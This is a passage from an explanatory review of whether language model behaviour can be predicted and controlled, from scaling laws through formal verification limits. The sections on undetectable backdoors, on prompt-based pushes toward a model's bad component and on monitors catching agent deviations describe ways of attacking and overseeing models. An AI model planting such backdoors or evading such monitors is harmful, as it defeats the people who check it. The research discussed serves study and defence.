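The developer searches for the best base learning rate on the small model, then uses the rules to calculate the values for the large one. The same approach works for the learning rate schedule, momentum, and constants that multiply a layer's output. It does not work for dropout or weight decay, methods that keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Theory supports the transfer across widths, but *Tensor Programs V* relies on experiments for depth, batch size and training time.

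A model with 6.7 billion parameters, trained with settings tuned on a 40-million-parameter model, beat the published results of the GPT-3 model of the same size. The tuning used 7% as much compute as the training. Simon and colleagues point out that the theory holds for networks of unlimited width and does not fully explain why the method works so well at practical widths. The theory predicts which settings will train a model efficiently, but not whether the model will be honest.

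### From loss to performance on tasks

Developers would like to predict what a model can do from its loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement in only 18, or 39%. In the others, performance fell with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, was too noisy to extrapolate, or showed no trend.

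The results also depended on details of the measurement. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of questions about conversations. RedPajama looked better when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code. On a test of common sense, performance rose and fell as scale increased in one research project but improved smoothly in another. The analysis reuses data from these two projects. Lourie and colleagues acknowledge that better methods may make such forecasts reliable.

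Behaviour is hard to predict partly because of how tests score answers. Suppose training raises the probability of the right answer from 20% to 45% and lowers that of a wrong one from 60% to 50%. The loss on the right answer halves, from 1.6 to 0.8, but the wrong answer is still more probable, so the model scores zero. A little more training might then produce a sudden jump in accuracy. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites this kind of scoring as one explanation for why the capabilities of the largest models have been hard to predict.

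Other results are more encouraging. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicted accuracy directly from training compute, with an average error below 3 percentage points for models trained with up to 6.7 times as much compute as those used for the fit. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) trained a network to forecast a model's accuracy from its earlier results and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula.

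These forecasts concern skills, and the 2025 formula used only models that already scored at least 5 points above guessing. If a behaviour is absent from all the small models, there is nothing to extrapolate. Later training also makes behaviours such as sycophancy harder to forecast. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that fine-tuning on instructions or preferences can substantially change performance while the computing power spent on the original training stays the same.

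### Same loss, different behaviour

The loss is an average over so many tokens that a large difference in one behaviour may barely affect it. For example, whether an assistant corrects a user's false claim or agrees with it might be decided at only one token in a thousand.

| | Loss on the other 999 tokens | Loss on the correcting token | Average loss | Probability of correcting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
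| Model A | 2.000 | 1.0 | 1.999 | 37% |
| Model B | 1.998 | 3.0 | 1.999 | 5% |

Two models can have the same average loss even if one is worse at a particular task, as long as it is slightly better at everything else. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) argues that the loss falls smoothly during training because it averages over many tokens that the model learns at different times. Two models can also make equally good predictions with different internal representations. *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that larger models did better on later tasks than smaller ones with the same loss.

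Chance also makes models differ. In one experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 small transformers of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40 digits. Models of the same size differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. At many sizes, some models had learned a method that works for longer numbers, others had not, and few were in between.

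They found something similar in a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. To avoid repeating its whole training, they made 80 copies, reset the last attention layer and output layer in each, and trained them further on news text with 10% multiple-choice questions. One group of copies scored near 0% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, because they had not learned to answer in the required format. The other group scored at least 25%, the level of guessing. The distribution of training losses across the 80 copies had a single smooth peak, so it did not reveal the split. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored at about the level of guessing or above.

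Larger models did not always avoid this split. Six-layer models learned from ambiguous examples to turn statements into questions. Most applied the correct rule of English grammar to every test sentence, but some applied a simpler, wrong rule to every one.

A sudden jump in ability can therefore come from a gradual change in the chance that a training run succeeds. Suppose failed runs score 10%, successful runs score 90%, and the chance of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four model sizes. The average score rises steadily from 26% to 42%, 58% and 74%. A laboratory that trains one model of each size might see scores of 10%, 10%, 90% and 90%.

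For behavioural control, a forecast therefore has to state how likely each outcome is, because a developer who trains one large model sees only one of the possible outcomes. Emergent misalignment also depended on the seed in three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models. Zhao and colleagues could do hundreds of runs only because their models were small or partly trained, so nobody knows how often runs of the largest models split into groups like these.

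### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues accept that their theory is a long way from behaviour. They compare learning mechanics to physics, mechanistic interpretability to biology, and the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals to psychology, and they expect interpretability to connect the other two. They offer this comparison in reply to sceptics who say that only high-level behaviour matters and that a theory of weights is too fine-grained to capture it.

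Another reason for doubt is that researchers have looked for such a theory for decades without finding it. Simon and colleagues reply that today's successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that major sciences usually took decades to develop. Some sceptics also think language models are too complicated to explain from first principles. Simon and colleagues answer that theories of single parts are useful long before anyone can explain the whole. µP supports this. But the theories that have proved useful so far mostly help developers train models efficiently, so they are weak evidence that control of behaviour will follow.

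They respond to the objection that the field needs a theory of data instead by saying that it needs both. The lack of a theory of data may be the most important gap for predicting behaviour, because a model learns sycophancy or honesty from patterns in its data that nobody can yet describe mathematically. They also doubt that AI systems will complete the theory alone, and argue that the people overseeing such systems would need a theory that humans can understand.

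### Choosing data to shape internal structure

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory gives a more specific account of which solution training prefers when several fit the data. It measures how much the weights can vary around a solution without raising the loss much. Consider the region of weights near a solution whose loss is within ε of the minimum. As ε approaches zero, the factor by which halving ε shrinks the region's volume approaches 2^−λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. With one weight and a loss of w², halving ε shrinks the region to 71% of its width, so the coefficient is 0.5. With the flatter loss w⁴, the region shrinks only to 84%, and the coefficient is 0.25.

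If two solutions have equal loss, Bayesian inference favours the one with the lower learning coefficient by a factor of roughly n^d, where n is the number of training examples and d is the difference between the two coefficients. With 10,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 100 to 1. Ordinary training is not Bayesian, and the claim that it favours the same solutions is still a hypothesis.

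Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, use this theory to choose training data. Both work at Timaeus, a research organisation. They measure a component, such as an attention head, by how much its weights can vary before the loss rises. They then estimate its susceptibility, which is how this measurement responds to slightly more weight on a particular piece of text. This needs no retraining, because they can make small random changes to the trained weights and record which quantities vary together. If the matrix χ holds all the susceptibilities, a small change dh in the data changes the measurements by

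dμ = χ dh

To get a desired change dμ in the measurements, they invert the equation to get dh = χ⁺dμ, where χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, a form of inverse that also exists for non-square matrices.

Suppose adding one percentage point of code to the training data raises one measurement by 2 and a second by 1, while adding one point of dialogue raises both by 1. To raise the first by 1 without changing the second, the developer adds one point of code and removes one point of dialogue. The first then changes by 2 − 1 = 1 and the second by 1 − 1 = 0. Influence functions also connect training data to results, but usually to a model's predictions rather than its internal structure.

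Wang and Murfet first tried this on a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters. They targeted the induction circuit, a set of attention heads that lets a model continue a phrase that appeared earlier in the text. The circuit barely formed when they gave no weight to the text that most involved it, and it formed sooner when they gave that text two or four times the usual weight. The theory predicted the direction of these changes, but not their size. Removing the text also had side effects, such as changes in how the model responded to numbers and word endings.

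In a second experiment, Wang and Murfet used the training data to choose between two rules that small transformers could learn. The models had to decide whether brackets were correctly nested, as in "(())". The training data contained no sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order, so a model could get every example right either by checking the nesting or by just comparing the two numbers. The researchers looked for examples that affected the coefficient of one solution more than that of the other, generated similar ones, and trained 100 models on each dataset.

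| Training data | Average accuracy on sequences that separate the rules |
|---|---|
| Original | 31.0% |
| With extra examples that are almost nested | 0.4% |
| With extra examples that have almost equal numbers | 49.7% |

A model that checks the nesting scores near 100%, and one that only compares the numbers scores near 0%. As predicted, the almost-nested examples made all 100 models learn to compare the numbers. The almost-equal examples moved models towards nesting, but not for the predicted reason. Wang and Murfet expected these examples to raise the coefficient of the counting solution. Instead, the examples lowered the coefficients of both solutions, and lowered the nesting solution's more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for the equation, which assumes tiny changes.

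Both rules give the same answer on every added example, so a developer could favour one rule without finding an example on which they disagree. But the method required models that had already learned each rule, and a test to tell them apart.

### What is missing between theory and behaviour

Wang and Murfet write that the connection between their measurements and behaviour, including safety, needs further study. To predict a named behaviour, a developer would need one more set of numbers, b, for how strongly the behaviour rate depends on each internal measurement:

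change in behaviour rate ≈ b · (χ dh)

If raising the first measurement by 1 lowers sycophancy by 3 percentage points, the change in code and dialogue should also lower it by 3 points. Researchers could use interpretability tools to estimate b, by finding internal quantities that control sycophancy and measuring how often the model is sycophantic as those quantities vary. But errors in χ and b multiply, so if each could be 30% higher than estimated, the true effect could be 69% larger than forecast. Both values may also change during training, and they would have to hold for models thousands of times larger than the one with the induction circuit.

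Fine-tuning may offer a more direct way to predict behaviour. Simon and colleagues cite evidence that it often changes a language model's outputs in nearly the way a linear approximation predicts. Where this approximation holds, researchers can calculate the whole course of fine-tuning from the gradients at the start. They could then predict a score for the behaviour itself, such as the log odds that the model agrees with a false claim, without first identifying the mechanism. These predictions would be least reliable when fine-tuning teaches a model something new, because linear approximations leave out the new features that a network develops during training.

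Either approach would need a test on behaviour. Researchers could publish a predicted sycophancy rate, with a margin of error, for each of several new datasets, and then train models on each dataset with many random seeds. If the theory worked, the measured rates would fall within the margins about as often as predicted.

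## Is exact control provably impossible?

Some kinds of control might be mathematically impossible even if a theory of training predicted behaviour rates accurately. Several published proofs appear to show this. Each depends on assumptions about the model or the people who train and use it, and most concern the worst case rather than how often a behaviour occurs.

### Rice's theorem

A property of a program is behavioural if it depends only on what the program does, not on how it is written, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. By Rice's theorem (1953), no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial behavioural property, such as never deleting the database.

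*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) gives the standard proof. The proof applies to the database as follows.

1. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the database.
2. Take any program P that leaves the database alone. Write a new program that runs P and then, if P stops, deletes the database.
3. The new program is safe exactly when P runs forever, so the checker could tell us whether any such program stops.
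4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, describes a program that no checker today could show to be safe or unsafe. The program searches for an exception to Goldbach's conjecture, which holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. Deciding whether the program is safe would therefore mean settling the conjecture, which is still an open problem in mathematics. Pérez-Acle also notes that watching a program for long enough will reveal a forbidden action if there is one, but no amount of watching can prove that the program will never take one.

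The theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever with unlimited memory. But a language model with a fixed number of layers and a limited context accepts a finite number of inputs, and each run ends after a known number of operations. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) notes that someone could in principle run such a network on every input and check every output.

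Checking every possible prompt is hopeless in practice. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. A billion billion computers, each checking a billion billion prompts a second, could test about 10⁵⁴ of them in a billion billion seconds, which is longer than the age of the universe.

A proof can cover many inputs at once, as interval verification does, but no fast method works for every network. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can determine if some input makes a transformer encoder, a close relative of the networks in chatbots, give a particular answer. No algorithm can do this for all of the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. With numbers of fixed width, as in real computers, an algorithm exists, but in some settings the problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so the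 worst-case time grows faster than any power of the problem's size.

The original difficulty returns with agents, which are models that a surrounding program runs repeatedly, feeding back the results of their actions. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), an earlier version of the paper by Melo and colleagues, explains that such a loop may never end even though each run of the model does. Limiting the number of steps makes the agent's behaviour decidable again. But Pérez-Acle proves that, for some programs, a checker that is always right needs about as much time as running the program up to the limit.

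### Unlikely behaviours and long prompts

In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove a result about prompts, which they call behaviour expectation bounds. They describe a model as a mixture of a well-behaved component and a badly behaved one. The bad component's weight, α, is its share of the probability before any prompt. A prompt acts as evidence about which component is producing the text, so a prompt that is more probable under the bad component raises that component's weight.

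Suppose α is one in a million, and each sentence of some prompt is 100 times as probable under the bad component as under the good one. After three sentences, the odds are about even, and after four, the bad component has a weight of 99%. If further training cuts α to one in a trillion, it takes six sentences to reach even odds. The theorem generalises this. If α is above zero, there is a prompt that makes the model's next sentence almost as bad, on average, as the bad component's, and it need not be longer than

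(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

sentences. Here ε is the remaining difference in behaviour, and β is a lower limit on how strongly each sentence favours the bad component, measured as an average log ratio. Making a behaviour a thousand times rarer therefore adds only a fixed amount to the length. Generating n answers and showing the user only the best one adds ln n to the numerator, which for 100 answers is one more sentence in the example.

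The proof relies on two strong assumptions. The components must stay distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, because otherwise further text stops shifting the weight between them. The bad component must also behave badly after every possible prompt. Anyone can write a model's probabilities as a mixture, but whether a real model has a component with these properties is an empirical question. Wolf and colleagues could not extract one from Llama 2, so they used a stand-in. The model's behaviour then changed after roughly as much text as the theory implied. This supports the theory but does not confirm its assumptions.

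The bound also gives no guarantee if it exceeds the longest prompt that a system accepts. It covers only models that developers control through training and prompts. It does not cover a mask that sets a token's probability to exactly zero or a separate filter that blocks the output. Wolf and colleagues also left out activation steering, which they hope will help.

They conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish. In their experiments, β was about five times as high for the safety-trained model as for the original one. If training also cut α from 1% to one in a million, ln(1/α) would triple, but the ratio ln(1/α)/β in the bound would still fall by 40%.

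The theorem matters mainly when the target is a zero rate of misbehaviour on every possible input. It doesn't prevent a developer from predicting how often a model misbehaves on ordinary customer questions. The theory even suggests that the effect of a prompt follows a regular curve, with each piece of text adding to the log odds of the behaviour, as in the equation of Bigelow and colleagues.

### Planted behaviours that nobody can detect

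To show that an intervention had no side effects, a developer has to look for behaviours that nobody has named. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that this search can fail even when such a behaviour exists. In the paper's example, a bank pays a dishonest company to train a model that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets anyone with a secret key change the decision by slightly altering an application.

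Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the company can hide a backdoor in any model if the bank can only submit applications and read the decisions. To find even one application on which the altered model differs from the original, the bank would have to break a digital signature scheme, the kind of cryptography that prevents people from forging signatures. Someone who can read the weights might still find this backdoor. The researchers also prove a stronger result, that some backdoors stay hidden even from an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. They prove this for only two simple designs, random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer of random weights.

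Both results assume that certain mathematical problems have no efficient solution, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. They also assume a dishonest trainer, so they do not show that ordinary training hides behaviours this way by accident. The stronger result requires the trainer to tamper with the random numbers that training uses.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who can only supply labelled training examples has much less power. The model can learn the secret rule only if the rule is learnable from such examples, and in that case a defender with equally many examples can recover it by running the same training. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor was both effective and impossible to recover. But the defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, so the result does not help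 someone who wants to know whether a model has one.

Goldwasser and colleagues discuss defences that don't require detecting the hidden behaviour. The trainer could prove that it ran the agreed procedure with properly random numbers, though this takes much more computation and doesn't protect a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the procedure. The customer could also add random noise to every input to disrupt the trigger, but must know roughly how much the trigger changes an input. A laboratory that controls its own training is better placed than a company that buys a finished model, because the buyer may be unable to rule out a hidden behaviour by inspecting the weights.

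### Which outputs a prompt can reach

A more constructive approach, from control theory, is to measure how much control is available. An output is reachable from a starting state if some input leads to it, and a system is controllable if every output is reachable from every starting state. In *What's the Magic Word?* (2023), Bhargava, Looi and colleagues applied these definitions to three language models with 7 to 40 billion parameters. The starting state was a short passage from Wikipedia, and they searched for up to 10 extra tokens that would make a chosen token the most probable continuation.

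| Chosen token | Reachable with up to 10 extra tokens |
|---|---|
| The one that really came next | At least 97% |
| One of the 75 that the model found most probable | At least 85% |
| One from anywhere in the model's ranking (Falcon-7B) | 46% |

These are lower limits, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt works. Bhargava and colleagues also prove an upper limit for a single attention layer. An output is unreachable if the fixed text pushes the layer further from it than the added tokens can offset. The maximum offset is proportional to the number of added tokens.

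Reachability is weaker than exact control. Suppose a user can request any level of formality from 0 to 1. If a request for 0.2 produces 0.8 and a request for 0.8 produces 0.2, both levels are reachable, but the model doesn't do what the user asks. *GenCtrl*, a toolkit from Apple (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026), therefore also measures calibration, which is how closely the output matches the request.

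GenCtrl comes with a guarantee that holds for any model, because it depends only on sampling. Divide the scale into N intervals and draw m random requests. With confidence 1 − δ, the sample will include every interval into which at least a share p of the outputs fall, provided that

m ≥ max(N, ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p))

For 10 intervals, a share of 5% and 95% confidence, 104 requests are enough. With a single interval, the calculation is almost exactly the rule of three.

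The researchers asked three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters for stories of a given formality, then told them how far off they were, for five turns. Without examples, no model could reach the whole range of formality. With five examples in the first request, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B could reach it from at least 90% of the conversation openings, and Qwen's median error was 0.09. But the models often overshot the target after a correction. A Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, given one turn and no examples, missed by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 for levels chosen at random. Gemma3-4B was almost perfectly calibrated when asked to write a string of a given length.

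Cheng and colleagues stress that the guarantee applies only to the chosen requests, openings and scoring method. It has a stated confidence and range, which most control methods lack, but a developer has to repeat the measurement for every new setting.

### Deviations over a long task

A small error rate can become a large one when an agent takes many steps. If each step has an independent probability p of deviating from the instructions, the chance of at least one deviation in n steps is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

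| Chance per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.001% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

By the same formula, small improvements in accuracy let an agent complete much longer tasks. With an error rate of 0.1% per step, an agent has a 50% chance of completing 693 steps without an error, and with 0.01%, it has the same chance of completing ten times as many. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) derives this relation, but finds that real models' accuracy changes from step to step and that they may correct their own mistakes.

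If a monitor uses such feedback to catch and reverse 90% of deviations, the chance that one remains after 1,000 steps falls from 63% to 9.5%. An agent may also recover by itself. If it has a 10% chance at each step of returning to its instructions, it spends only about 1% of its steps off course in the long run, though its chance of deviating at least once in 1,000 steps is still 63%. The 1% matters more when a conversation drifts in tone, but a single deviation is enough to delete a database, so that kind of action has to be checked beforehand.

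Errors may also cluster. Suppose an agent never deviates in 99% of tasks but deviates at 10% of steps in the other 1%. The average rate is still 0.1% per step, but only 1% of 1,000-step tasks contain a deviation, and each of those contains about 100. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, calls independent errors "a useful null model, not an empirically confirmed law". It suggests that long tasks may instead either go well or go badly wrong, and that nobody can yet reliably predict which.

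Measurements don't settle the matter, partly because most of them track whether a system completes a task, not whether it departs from instructions. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord suggested that agents might fail at a constant rate for each minute a person would need for the task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports that he has since concluded that the rate probably falls as a task goes on.

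The 2026 paper objects that a mixture of easy and hard tasks would look the same. Suppose half the tasks have a failure rate of 1% per step and half have 0.01%. After 100 steps, most of the surviving runs are on easy tasks, so the average failure rate has fallen from about 0.5% to 0.28%, even though no single task's rate has changed. Repeated runs of the same task can separate the two explanations. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) varied the length of tasks within fixed families and found that success fell geometrically, as a constant error rate implies. Success fell fastest on a task in which one early mistake spoiled everything after it.

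### Worst cases and averages

These theorems apply to guarantees that cover every input or every program, and do not prevent a developer from predicting how often a behaviour occurs. Pérez-Acle ran simulations on 2.2 million random programs and on programs designed to defeat the checker, and describes the obstruction as "adversarial rather than typical". But random programs are not language models, and people who search for jailbreaks deliberately create adversarial cases.

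Mathematical limits on averages also exist, but they mostly help a developer plan. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives the highest average reward a model can reach at a given distance from the base model. Generating several answers and keeping the best one comes close to this limit. If 60% of a model's answers are acceptable, the best of four independent answers is acceptable 97% of the time. This assumes a perfect judge, just as the theoretical limit assumes an ideal reward.

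### Networks built to be checkable

A developer needs only one network that is both useful and possible to check, not a method that can check every possible network. In *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, Hasan (2026) proves that any fixed, sound verifier fails to certify some compliant systems once they are complex enough. In response, Hasan proposes supplying each system with its own proof, which a simple program can then check. Pérez-Acle likewise argues that a gatekeeper can reject safe programs that lack a proof, as long as it accepts the ones it must accept.

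The proof by Goldwasser and colleagues does not rule out this approach. An efficient test that certified the networks produced by honest training, and never certified a network with a backdoor, would make backdoors detectable. Undetectable backdoors can therefore exist only where no such test can certify honestly trained networks either.

Melo and colleagues propose building AI systems only from parts with a proven property, joined by operations that preserve it. For instance, if two components always output a number between 0 and 1, so does their average. They also require every system to stop after a limited number of steps. Where no such construction is available, they suggest filtering outputs through a judge program. It replaces any output it rejects with a harmless standard answer, so the system releases only outputs that pass its check.

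The paper describes no experiments, and Melo and colleagues acknowledge that defining the judge is the main difficulty. Nobody has yet found network components that preserve honesty the way averaging numbers keeps the result within their range. A judge that examines one output at a time might approve a series of commands that are harmless separately but together destroy a database. It would have to examine the whole sequence to catch this, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the length of the task.
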